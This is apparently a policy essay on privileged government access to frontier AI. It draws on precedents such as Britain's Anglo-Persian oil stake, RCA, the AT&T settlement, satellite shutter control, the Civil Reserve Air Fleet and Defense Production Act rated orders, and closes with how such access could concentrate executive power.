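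A sovereign model would make Britain less vulnerable to decisions in Washington, but it wouldn't make it any easier for developers to refuse British officials. The British coalition's best-known members already sell to the Ministry of Defence and would risk a lot of other business by refusing a request from it. If Britain had only one national model, its developers would have some bargaining power because the ministry couldn't easily turn to another domestic supplier, but companies that depend on the ministry for much of their income might not dare to use that power.

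## Precedents in which protection bought priority: oil, radio and the telephone

Governments made similar bargains with private companies long before AI. In 1914 Britain bought a majority of an oil company to fuel its navy. In 1919 the US Navy helped create an American radio company, and in the 1950s the Pentagon helped the telephone company AT&T keep its manufacturing arm. Both governments generally got the supplies they wanted but had less success directing the companies, and the protection continued after its original reason had weakened or disappeared.

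### The Royal Navy's oil company

By 1914 the Royal Navy had built or adapted nearly 250 warships to burn oil, and some could burn nothing else. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the navy, told MPs that the price the navy paid for oil had more than doubled within a few years (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1914). Standard Oil dominated the market in America, and Shell and its partner Royal Dutch dominated it elsewhere. Churchill expected that, unless the government acted first, Shell would absorb the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which had the right to extract oil across much of Persia (now Iran).

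He wanted the company mainly for bargaining power in peacetime. He wasn't worried about running out of oil in a war. He argued that a country that commanded the sea could always get oil if it paid enough, and that the navy already had many months' reserve.

The government first planned only a long supply contract. Ministers then reasoned that the contract would make the company much more valuable, and that the state should share in a gain it had created. Supporters of government stakes in AI developers make a similar argument today.

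According to The Spectator (1914), the state invested £2.2 million: £2 million in ordinary shares, £1,000 in preference shares and £199,000 in debentures (loans to the company). *Moguls and Mandarins*, a history of the period, gives the state's share as 51% (in *The Purchase of the British Government's Shares in the British Petroleum Company*), while Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* gives 53%. The majority may have been smaller still, since a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Oil for British Navy*, put it at 2,000 votes. If each share carried one vote, the state would have held barely over half of the votes.

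In return, the navy got a long-term contract for fuel. Churchill said it would cover less than half of the navy's needs, at prices that varied with the company's profits, but he kept the exact figures secret. He said the negotiations were for a 20-year contract, whereas Encyclopaedia Iranica gives 30 years. He argued that if the navy paid too much, the Treasury would get the money back as a shareholder. This was only partly true, because private shareholders would receive some of it.

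### Two directors with a veto

The government could appoint two directors, and either could block any decision of the board. The other directors could appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy. Churchill told MPs that the government could instead appoint a majority of the board, but eight years later the government still had only two directors on it.

The Treasury also limited how they would use the veto. In a letter to the company dated 20 May 1914, it promised to intervene only on matters of general policy, and gave four examples:

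- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the business or a change in its status
- new drilling and the location of wells
- sales of oil to foreigners, or unusually long contracts with others that might endanger deliveries to the navy

The Treasury called this an assurance and refused to make it binding. The government published the full letter only in 1929, after critics suggested using the state's position to force down petrol prices (Hansard, 1929). Ministers cited the letter and took no action. They had also concluded that British prices were no higher than world prices, so the episode doesn't prove that they would have tolerated overcharging.

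Parliament approved the purchase by 254 votes to 18, according to the New Zealand Herald (1914), without seeing the price of the oil. Less than two weeks later, MPs asked why the government's map showed one of the oil areas in Persia when the land had been transferred to Turkey. Churchill replied that Persia had kept actual possession of it until the middle of June.

MPs found it hard to follow the investment after that. In Hansard (1918), one MP complained that the government had made no statement on the company's progress since 1914, and a minister referred him to the company's reports. In March 1922 another MP asked which department gave the two directors their instructions. The Chancellor answered that they consulted the Treasury or the Admiralty, "as the case may be".

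That same month the government wanted another £950,000 to finish paying for its shares, and MPs disagreed about whether the state controlled the company. In Hansard (1922), Colonel Wedgwood, who wanted the company to do more to develop its shale mines in Scotland, argued that two directors on a board of nine or ten couldn't dictate policy. Sir Frederick Banbury replied that the two could block anything, including the request for money that MPs were debating. Both men had a point, since a veto could have stopped the company from closing a mine but couldn't make it invest in one.

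The state also lost some of the people who knew the bargain best. Admiral Edmond Slade had led the government's inspection of the oilfields, and Sir Frederick Black had helped negotiate the purchase. By December 1919, Slade was the company's vice-chairman and Black a managing director, according to Hansard (1919). Neither appointment was necessarily improper, but an official who hopes to join a company has a reason not to bargain too hard with it.

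### The cost of defending the oil

The government bought shares in the company to get cheaper fuel. During the 1914 debate, an opposition MP who had worked in Persia warned that it would have to defend its new property against local tribes and neighbouring armies. Churchill expected local guards to protect the pipeline. In the First World War, members of the Bakhtiari tribe attacked it with German encouragement and temporarily interrupted the flow of oil. Britain created a military force, the South Persia Rifles, to protect its oil interests. Officials also issued a wartime regulation against leaving the company without a consul's consent, according to the description of an archive file in the Qatar Digital Library.

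The investment was very profitable, though. By 1951 the British government had put in about £5 million and received £49 million in dividends and £175 million in tax, according to an estimate that Encyclopaedia Iranica quotes. Iran received £118 million for its oil, about half as much as the British state.

Iranian governments had objected to the terms for decades, and the country nationalised its oil industry in 1951. The most effective check on the arrangement therefore came from Iran, which had no representative on the company's board. After nationalisation, the British government kept its shares in the company, later renamed British Petroleum, and sold most of them in stages between 1977 and 1987.

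### How the US Navy helped create RCA

After the First World War, British Marconi wanted to buy 24 Alexanderson alternators from General Electric for just over $3 million. These machines could send radio signals reliably across an ocean, and Marconi wanted exclusive use of them. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers feared it would dominate long-distance radio too.

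*The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's Owen Young in New York on 7 April 1919, and more of the company's leaders the next day. Bullard asked them to stop the sale for patriotic reasons. The directors answered that they had a duty to their shareholders to recover development costs of more than $1 million and that no American company could afford the machines, but they gave up the sale.

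During those two days, Bullard told Young that President Wilson took a personal interest in the matter. Howeth, a retired Navy captain, thinks Bullard probably had instructions from the president but found no written record of them. Nobody examined Wilson's part closely until 1929, by which time he and Bullard were both dead. General Electric had turned down a large sale partly because of an oral message it could not verify.

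Under a draft agreement completed by the end of May, the Navy would in return urge Congress to give a new radio corporation an American monopoly in low-frequency radio, which was used for long distances. The Navy and General Electric would license patents to each other, and a senior naval officer would sit in on board meetings. But the Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, wouldn't sign without consulting colleagues in the Cabinet and Congress, because the agreement appeared to create a monopoly. Young had assumed the officers spoke for the government. His company went ahead without the agreement.

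The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was incorporated on 17 October 1919 and took over British Marconi's American affiliate. British Marconi had agreed to sell its shares in the affiliate partly because its directors believed Congress might ban foreign control of American radio stations. Under RCA's rules, every director had to be a US citizen and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the stock.

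RCA invited the president to nominate a naval officer to attend its meetings. Bullard got the job and, by Howeth's count, attended 29 of 32. He could present the government's views on radio, but the company's rules let the directors decide how far the government could take part in running the company. This arrangement gave the government much less power than the British veto. Bullard was also a doubtful choice as a watchdog, since he had helped found the company and was openly proud of it.

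### From a patent pool to an antitrust case

No company owned enough patents to build a complete radio system, so the Navy wrote to General Electric and AT&T asking them to reach an agreement that would make vacuum tubes available. Members of the patent pool that emerged could use one another's patents, and RCA collected the royalties and shared them out. Macmillan's *Regulating a New Medium*, a textbook account, lists the Navy's own patents among those in the pool. AT&T made most of the transmitters, while General Electric and later Westinghouse made the receivers.

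Without the pool, each company could have stopped the others from building good equipment. But the pool made it hard for outsiders to enter the market. A newcomer with a better receiver might still need a licence from RCA, whose owners also made receivers.

In 1930 the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against the companies, whose combination another department had encouraged. A settlement two years later made RCA independent of General Electric and Westinghouse. Broadcasting Telecasting, a trade magazine, later described the result as the end of cross-ownership among RCA, its partners and AT&T.

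The Navy achieved its main aim within months, because RCA was handling transatlantic messages under American control by March 1920. But the Navy didn't gain lasting influence over the company. Howeth dates the decline of the Navy's control over radio policy to Daniels's refusal to sign. Less than three years later, Young said he knew of no department that could speak with authority on radio.

### The Pentagon's defence of AT&T

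By the middle of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, accusing it of anticompetitive practices in making and selling telephone equipment. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, according to the history website Bunk.

The same government depended on AT&T for weapons. In 1949 President Truman asked the company to take over management of the Sandia laboratory, which engineered nuclear weapons. Western Electric was also the main contractor for the Nike anti-aircraft missile. Officials who relied on this work had good reason to fear that a break-up would disrupt it.

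The Eisenhower administration inherited the case in 1953. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, had 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. According to History of Computer Communications, Justice Department officials suggested at private meetings that they might drop the demand for a break-up if AT&T gave them something that would save face. AT&T's general counsel, T. B. Price, wrote in a memorandum that Attorney General Herbert Brownell had said "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and had suggested that AT&T could find practices to give up without real injury to its business. The memorandum is one side's record of a private conversation, but it fits the eventual settlement.

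AT&T also asked the Defense Department to intervene. Defense Secretary Charles E. Wilson had a letter hand-delivered to Brownell, urging him to end the case without separating Western Electric from AT&T. Wilson argued that a separation would damage defence work.

The two sides settled in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents royalty-free. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. The settlement exempted work for the federal government, so the Pentagon could keep buying from AT&T.

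Outsiders had little chance to object before the deal was done. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, describes a "firestorm of public criticism". A House Judiciary subcommittee held hearings in 1958. One volume of the record, *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice* (1958), runs to more than 700 pages. The hearings exposed the private negotiations but did not reverse the settlement.

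Some Justice Department lawyers still resented it. The department sued again in 1974, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. AT&T kept its manufacturing business, so the local companies no longer shared an owner with the factory that supplied them. The *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* describes the break-up as the kind of remedy the department had sought for over three decades.

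### What opening the patents did

The 1956 settlement gave economists a rare chance to measure what the public gained from conditions on a protected company. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether later inventors built more on AT&T's patents once these were free to use. They compared how often new patents cited the patents AT&T had to license with how often they cited closely matched patents belonging to other companies.

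In a working paper of the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that the settlement increased follow-on innovation based on AT&T's patents by 17% relative to matched patents. Most of the increase came from young and small companies.

However, the lasting gains were all outside telecommunications, probably because AT&T still owned both the telephone network and the factory that supplied it. A small company could use AT&T's patents to make a better hearing aid and sell it to the public, but the main potential customer for a better telephone switch was AT&T, which already had its own supplier.

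The comparison relies on citations, which are an imperfect measure of invention because a patent may cite an earlier one that contributed little. Matching also can't fully rule out that AT&T's patents had more potential than the others to begin with. Even so, the difference between industries is useful to anyone drafting terms for a protected company, because opening up the company's technology does little for competitors if the company still controls access to the customers.

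### Why the state got supplies more easily than control

A state can check whether it is getting what it ordered. The Admiralty could count tons of oil, and the Pentagon could test a missile. Control is harder to secure because the state has to decide what it wants from the company, and its departments often disagree. The U.S. Navy wanted a strong American radio company, while the Justice Department wanted competition. In Britain, some MPs wanted Anglo-Persian to protect jobs and others wanted dividends. A company can look for allies inside a divided government, as AT&T did.

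A department that depends on a company is therefore a poor judge of how long to protect it. If an intelligence agency came to rely on one developer's model, it would have a reason to oppose an antitrust case against that developer or to play down poor safety test results. If the agency warned that acting against the developer would disrupt its work, it might well be right, but someone outside the agency should decide how much weight to give the warning.

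Protection also tended to outlast the reason for it. Radio was under American control by 1920, yet General Electric and Westinghouse held on to RCA until 1932. The Korean War ended in 1953, but AT&T settled on favourable terms more than two years later and remained intact until 1984. Britain kept its oil shares for decades after Iran nationalised the fields that were the reason for buying them.

None of the three arrangements had an effective end date, and each benefited people who could defend it. The British Treasury, for example, collected dividends from its shares. When Banbury urged the government in 1922 to sell while the price was high, opponents of a sale could point to payouts of 20% a year. The investment had originally been justified by the navy's fuel costs, but profit was now a reason to keep the shares.

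Some of this protection may have lasted because the need for it did, since the navy still needed oil and the Cold War outlasted the Korean War. These cases are also famous, and historians probably pay less attention to arrangements that ended quietly and on time. The cases therefore show that temporary protection can easily become permanent, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

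### Oil could not do an official's work

AI differs from all three precedents because a model can do some of the work of officials. Oil made a destroyer faster, but the navy still needed sailors and officers to run it. Radio and telephones carried instructions to people who could question or disobey them. A government that secures a supply of models also secures a kind of labour, because a model can read intercepted messages, pick out people to investigate and draft the orders to investigate them.

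Unlike oil, which burned the same way whoever had sold it, an AI model is also shaped by its developer's training, which affects how it answers long after delivery. A government that has the model but little say over its training therefore lacks a kind of control that the Admiralty did not need over its oil.

Losing access to a model could also be harder to recover from than losing a supply of oil. Churchill said that if the navy lost its Persian oil, it would only have to pay more for oil from elsewhere. But if an agency has replaced most of its analysts with a model, then loses the model and has no suitable substitute, it can't quickly rehire people who have found other jobs, or replace what they knew.

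## Precedents in which payment bought guaranteed capacity: satellites, aircraft and rated orders

The bargains over oil, radio and telephones tied a government to one company for years. The American military has also made narrower deals for satellite images and airliners, in which it pays for first call on what a company makes or runs and otherwise leaves the company alone. A Cold War statute, the Defense Production Act, lets it put its orders ahead of a manufacturer's other work without a prior deal.

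### Shutter control

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to run a satellite that photographs the Earth. The licence may require the company to stop taking or selling pictures when officials say so, a power known as shutter control. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the department sorts satellites into three tiers:

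- **Tier 1:** sellers outside the American licensing system, such as foreign companies, already offer much the same images.
- **Tier 2:** only other American licence-holders offer them.
- **Tier 3:** nobody else offers them.

Shutter control applies only to tiers 2 and 3, presumably because restricting an American company achieves little if its customers can buy the same images abroad. When foreign competitors catch up, the department moves the satellite to a lower tier.

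The Secretary of Defense decides when national security requires a restriction, and the Secretary of State decides when foreign policy requires one. Neither may delegate the decision. They must describe the interest at risk, and the restriction should be as small in area and as short as possible. Officials must also consider milder measures, such as delaying the pictures or reducing their quality, but the procedure gives companies no right to sue if officials ignore it.

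An earlier version of this power existed in 2001. News organisations had promised to challenge its first use as a prior restraint, a government ban imposed before publication, which American courts almost never allow. They never brought the challenge, because the government found another way to keep the pictures private.

### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

In October 2001, the company Space Imaging ran Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could show objects about a metre across. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, part of the Pentagon, bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the Afghanistan region. The contract took effect on 7 October but covered images taken since 11 September.

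AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, published by a military communications association, puts the contract at more than $1.9 million. The agency paid $20 per square kilometre for the images it received, and the two sides could renew the deal each month. UPI (2001) reported a price of more than $1 million for the first deal, while The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky* reported at least $2 million a month. The agency refused to tell UPI what it had paid.

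At $20 per square kilometre, $1.9 million would buy one image of about 95,000 square kilometres, roughly 15% of Afghanistan. The exclusive rights covered the whole country, so the agency could withhold images of a far larger area from the public than it paid to have photographed.

The agency renewed the contract on 5 November and said it would hold the images back until at least 5 January 2002, 90 days after the contract took effect. A Space Imaging official later told RCFP, a press-freedom group, that the contract had ended and all the images were available. He added that the government had never used shutter control against the company in three and a half years of operation.

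The purchase removed one way for journalists to check claims about the bombing. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* says news organisations tried to buy images of Daruta, where air raids had reportedly killed many civilians. The Pentagon said it had hit nearby training camps. A Guardian correspondent alleged that the agency decided to buy the rights on 10 October, after these requests, and backdated the deal. Space Imaging's chief executive told AFCEA that talks about guaranteed supply had begun in August. Both accounts could be true if the agency added exclusivity late to a deal already under discussion. An agency spokesman said censorship was "an additional benefit", not the main purpose.

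Independent analysts could use such images to check military footage. After the Pentagon released video of an air strike on military jets at Kabul airport, an analyst at GlobalSecurity.org, a research organisation, found an Ikonos image taken 18 months earlier that showed the same aircraft in exactly the same positions. He concluded that they were derelict cargo planes.

Relief agencies lost a possible way to find refugees. Ken Bacon, the president of Refugees International, told The Nation that the United Nations had reported 229 groups of displaced people in Afghanistan, but his organisation didn't know where they were. He acknowledged that the organisation would also have needed help to interpret the images. The contract let the mapping agency share pictures with aid groups, so their access depended on one of the parties to the war. Several groups had asked for pictures but had not reached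 an agreement when The Nation went to press.

The purchase worked because Space Imaging had no close competitor. On 18 October a rival launched a satellite that could take sharper images. It would be ready for use in January, and the agency would then have had to buy both companies' images to get the same secrecy.

Its later contracts put more emphasis on supply. One gave Space Imaging at least $120 million over three years, and up to $500 million over five, for worldwide imaging capacity, according to SpaceNews. Another, with the competitor DigitalGlobe, gave the agency a role in developing the next generation of satellites, priority in choosing what they photographed, and broad rights to share the results. Such a contract gives the government priority without necessarily excluding other customers.

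### Restrictions by request in 2026

During the war with Iran, the US government restricted satellite images without publicly invoking shutter control or announcing a purchase. In March 2026 Planet Labs began delaying its images of the region by 14 days. On 4 April it said it would withhold them indefinitely at the government's request (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Planet said the government had asked all image providers to do this. A competitor, Vantor, said nobody had contacted it, though it had imposed controls of its own.

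TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* quotes Planet as saying it would "voluntarily withhold" the images until the conflict ended, except for some it would release case by case if they were urgently needed or in the public interest. Journalists had recently used satellite images to conclude that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where about 175 people died, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

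Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026), but the government was pressing companies again by November (Abdel-Ghani, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, 2026, citing the New York Times). Officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to target American troops (Militarnyi, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026). That is a serious reason for some restriction, but Planet's latest limits also cover Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images help people assess harm to civilians (Euronews, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026).

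If the government had used its licensing power, a cabinet secretary would have had to justify the restriction and look for a smaller one. If it had bought the images, it would at least have had to decide each month whether to keep paying. A request required neither, and the government's June request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 had the same weakness.

### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of aircraft that airlines promise to make available to the US military in an emergency. In return, the Pentagon offers those airlines its peacetime transport business, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The airlines also promise crews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

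Around 1990 the Air Force was paying 32 airlines about $700 million a year, an average of about $22 million each, according to StrategyPage's *Air Transportation* (2003). If most of this money paid for flights the military needed anyway, the emergency guarantee cost much less.

The military can activate the fleet in three stages, which make progressively more aircraft available. Stage I is for a regional crisis, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilisation. According to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It’s Been Activated*, an airline has 24, 48 or 72 hours to get an aircraft ready, depending on the stage. The military then assigns the missions, but the airline continues to operate and maintain the aircraft.

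The Pentagon has activated the fleet three times:

- **The Gulf War, August 1990 to May 1991.** Stage I provided 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft. In January the military moved to Stage II, which raised the totals to as many as 77 and 39. Airlines in the fleet flew 5,460 missions and carried 726,000 passengers, at a cost of $1.4 billion, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*. That is about $256,000 per mission.
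- **The invasion of Iraq, 2003.** The military called on 22 airlines for 78 aircraft.
- **The evacuation from Afghanistan, August 2021.** Six airlines supplied 18 aircraft under Stage I, according to We Are The Mighty's *Everything you need to know about the Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

Air & Space Forces Magazine also counts the Berlin Airlift, but that ended in 1949, before the fleet existed. The military has never activated Stage III.

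Activation costs an airline more when demand for air travel is high. StrategyPage noted in 2003 that airlines could easily volunteer aircraft because demand was low. In a busy summer, an airline that gives up aircraft may lose passengers to a competitor that doesn't. The stages reduce this cost because each company gives up only a few aircraft in a small emergency.

### Rated orders and production funding

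Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require companies to give its orders priority even if they never agreed to do so. An agency or its contractor puts a rating on an order, and the supplier must generally accept it and, if it conflicts with ordinary orders, fill it first. The supplier also puts the rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority given to a missile order can extend to the company that makes the missile's screws.

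Ratings have two ranks, DO and DX. A DO order takes priority over unrated orders, and a DX order takes priority over both. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programmes that its most senior officials have approved.

If a manufacturer has ten transformers ready for a supermarket chain and an air base places a DO order for four, six remain for the chain. If a missile programme then places a DX order for eight, the base gets two and the chain gets none. The manufacturer may not charge the government more than it would charge a similar customer. The act protects the manufacturer if the chain sues over the delay.

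Title III of the act lets the government pay for production capacity that doesn't yet exist. The government can make loans, guarantee private loans, buy equipment for factories or promise to buy their output. Officials must generally first find that the country needs the product and that private industry wouldn't supply it in time without help. The act also lets the government set up voluntary agreements with industry, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

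AI developers could also benefit from the act, as OpenAI hoped to when it asked for priority orders for turbines and transformers.

### Does the act reach AI models?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic but instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, so the threat didn't lead to a court ruling on how far the act reaches.

A legal analysis published by Lawfare and the institute LawAI argues that the answer depends on what the government demands:

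1. **Faster access to the ordinary product.** This fits the act best. The government would move to the front of the queue for a service that Anthropic already sells, much as it does when it buys other software and IT services.
2. **Access without contractual limits.** This is open to dispute. The government could say that it wants the same model on different terms. Anthropic could say that a model without its usage restrictions is a new product, which the statute doesn't clearly let the government demand.
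3. **A retrained model.** This looks much more like a new product. The government's best argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but a court might want clearer permission from Congress for such a large power.

The Commerce Department's rules on rated orders strengthen the developer's case on the second and third demands. A supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for a product the supplier doesn't supply. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The argument would be stronger if the policy applied to every customer than if the developer had written it only for the Pentagon.

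The rules also let a company refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A developer could use this exception to refuse to supply an unreleased model, so a rated order would be a poor way to get early access.

But the act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary for national defence, a power the government has used much less since the Cold War. Government lawyers might argue that this power overrides a developer's terms, although they would have to explain how removing a usage limit "allocates" anything. Its clearest use for AI would be to reserve computing capacity when there isn't enough for everyone.

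### From 51 prime contractors to five

A priority order is most useful when the government can choose between suppliers. The Pentagon's 2022 report on competition in the defence industry found that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which sell major systems directly to the government, had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. The number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three.

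The government had encouraged the consolidation. Military budgets were falling after the Cold War, and in 1993 Pentagon officials told company executives to expect many firms to disappear. Mergers offered a way to save money on half-empty factories. The figures don't show how much prices later rose, or how many of the 51 companies would have survived without the mergers.

The mergers made the Pentagon and its remaining suppliers dependent on each other. If only one company can maintain a fighter aircraft, the Pentagon can't easily cancel that company's contract over poor work, and may have to help it through a bad year. But the company can't sell the fighter to the public and needs government approval to export it. Each side can therefore do the other a lot of harm, which discourages both from carrying out threats.

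Frontier AI, like missile manufacturing, has few suppliers, but the largest AI developers depend much less on Pentagon orders than missile manufacturers do. Their relationship with the government would more closely resemble a missile manufacturer's if a developer came to rely on government computing, or if an agency built so much around one model that it couldn't replace it.

### Rights in technical data

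The government tries to limit its dependence on manufacturers by acquiring rights to technical data, such as drawings, specifications and repair instructions. Under the Pentagon's standard rules, its rights depend mainly on who paid for development:

| Who paid for development | What the government may usually do with the data |
|---|---|
| The government | Use and share it for any purpose |
| Both | Use and share it for government purposes, including competitions, usually for five years, then for any purpose |
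| The company | Use it internally, but not give it to another manufacturer except in limited cases |

If the government helped pay to develop a radar, it could give the drawings to a second company and ask that company to make spare parts. It usually couldn't do this if the first company had paid for all the development, although it normally gets broader rights to basic information for operating and maintaining equipment.

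These rights are useful only if the government also has the data. An agency that didn't order the drawings at the start may have to buy them later, when the manufacturer has no competitor and can charge a high price. Even complete drawings may leave out skills that the company's workers learned on the job.

The rules give the government little leverage over frontier models, because private investors pay for most of their development and agencies generally buy commercial software under the seller's licence. A developer will also guard model weights more closely than a manufacturer guards its drawings, because anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model right away, while a competitor with the drawings still has to build a factory.

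An agency can still make leaving a supplier cheaper by requiring open formats, as the GSA did in its March draft, for its data, its test results and the instructions it wrote for the model.

### Which designs have limits?

Each design answers some of the questions that a contract for AI capacity would raise, but none answers all of them.

| Design | What triggers it | What the government pays | When it ends | What the public can see |
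|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter control | A cabinet secretary's finding | No fee set in the procedure | After the shortest period necessary, with no fixed date | The rules, but not necessarily each decision |
| The 2001 image purchase | A contract | At least $1 million, by the lowest report | Monthly, unless renewed | That it existed, and some of its terms |
| The 2026 image requests | An official request | No payment reported | When the conflict ends, in Planet's April case | What companies and the press disclose |
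| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Activation at one of three stages | Peacetime business, then payment for flights | When the military ends the activation | The stages, and the aircraft called up |
| Rated orders | A rating on a defence order | The normal contract price | On delivery | The rules, but few individual orders |

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is the best precedent for an AI agreement because the supplier knows in advance what it may have to provide, and a small emergency doesn't allow the government to take everything. A drafter could define the stages by how much computing the government may claim, and specify which official can activate each one.

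The incentive would be harder to copy with AI developers. Peacetime charter work can persuade an airline to commit aircraft, but a developer with tens of billions of dollars in sales may not care much about a small government contract. The government might have to pay a separate fee to keep computers available.

### What changes when the product can be copied

A model can serve the government and other customers at the same time if there are enough computers to run it, whereas an aircraft carrying soldiers can't also carry tourists. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for running its model and its other customers use 90,000 on a normal day. If an agency claims 5,000, nobody else loses service. If it claims 20,000, the others lose 10,000 chips, or about 11% of the capacity they were using. A capacity agreement should therefore give the government priority access to computing only up to a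 stated amount, and only during a shortage.

The 2001 contract bought both a supply of images and a promise that nobody else would see them. An AI agreement should price and justify access and exclusivity separately, because the government can use a model without excluding anyone else. As the satellite tiers suggest, exclusivity could also end automatically once a comparable model is available elsewhere.

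Access to a model can also be harder to end than access to aircraft. When the military deactivates the air fleet, the airlines get their aircraft back. An agency with its own copy of a model can keep using it after the emergency unless someone confirms that the agency has deleted every copy. Ending access is easier if the developer runs the model, as airlines operate their own aircraft during an activation.

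The public may not notice when a government activates its guaranteed AI capacity. Travellers and reporters can see airliners carrying troops, but extra computing for an agency looks like any other traffic in a data centre. An AI agreement would have to require a record of who activated it, when, and how much capacity the government used.

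## How privileged access could concentrate political power

Even a dictator needs thousands of people to collect taxes, read intercepted messages and guard prisons. AI could do some of that work, and a government with privileged access to the best models could put them to use before anyone else was able to respond. The argument that this would concentrate political power has five steps, and some have much better evidence than others:

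1. Rulers need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse, leak or delay (observed).
2. AI can replace some of those people (observed for a few tasks, predicted for most).
3. If only the executive has the best models, legislatures, courts and opponents lack equal means (mostly predicted).
4. Secrecy hides how the executive uses AI (the secrecy is observed, its full effect on AI oversight predicted).
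5. Control over a developer's permissions discourages criticism (pressure on one developer observed, silence among the others predicted).

### Why rulers need cooperation

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) recalls Harry Truman's 1952 prediction that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders and "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein explains that civil servants can work slowly, misread their instructions or not know what the president wants.

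Some officials resist on purpose. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the law protects officials who refuse illegal orders, that a later administration may prosecute those who follow them, and that many officials have moral limits. Officials also talk to the press. The public learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, for example, because insiders spoke up.

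A refusal can matter even if someone else carries out the order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, so a third official dismissed the prosecutor. The resignations helped cause a public outcry, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

But people are an unreliable safeguard. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in March 1968, and the public didn't find out until November 1969. During the Second World War, the US government found enough willing officials and soldiers to intern about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. Officials can also obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose, so making a government less dependent on their goodwill has real benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and some of them want AI to play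 a large role in public administration.

### Doing the same work with fewer people

Suppose a government wants to read a million personal files to find people who might organise opposition to it. If each file takes 30 minutes and an employee works 1,800 hours a year, the job needs about 280 staff-years. If a capable model reads every file and passes 1% of them to a person, the human part of the job falls to less than three staff-years.

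The smaller team is less likely to include someone who objects. If each person independently has a 1% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one does is about 94% with 280 people and 3% with three. The real difference could be larger, because a ruler can find three loyal people more easily than 280. But someone who runs the whole system knows far more than a clerk with one pile of files, and so has more to reveal.

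AI may already save labour on this scale at the Pentagon, where Rozenshtein says 20 people using Project Maven, an image-analysis programme, can do work that once took 2,000. He doesn't compare the quality of the work, and savings in military image analysis may not carry over to a tax office or a court.

The US government has also used AI to assess its own employees. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal staff an offer of deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies, according to Rozenshtein. DOGE then asked employees to describe what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could search every official email for dissent or disloyalty. It probably could, but he doesn't claim that DOGE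 did this.

AI has not yet replaced officials wholesale, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to take over many civil servants' tasks and, unless the law requires otherwise, to obey superiors and keep their secrets. Such obedience isn't inevitable, because developers already train models to refuse some requests. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a civil servant who is afraid of losing her job. However, the Pentagon has asked at least one developer for a model that rarely refuses, so governments may not want this safeguard.

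Governments adopt software slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch and expect it to keep lagging behind private companies. The delay gives legislators time to act, but it offers little protection against a small unit that reports directly to a leader, because such a unit can adopt AI without waiting for the rest of the bureaucracy.

A model's errors may not slow an abusive project much. If the model wrongly flags 1% of a million people's files, 10,000 people come under suspicion. A benefits agency that made so many mistakes would face lawsuits and angry voters, but a ruler who wanted to frighten the opposition might not care.

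### Presidential control through AI

Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could strengthen an American president. Four of them would let the president do more:

- **Emergency powers.** AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could justify emergency measures that never end. The country already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies.
- **Enforcement.** Agencies could detect every violation of a law instead of choosing which ones to pursue.
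- **Propaganda.** The First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government itself may say, and AI could produce a different message for every citizen at almost no cost.
- **National security.** Automated operations could finish before Congress or the courts heard about them.

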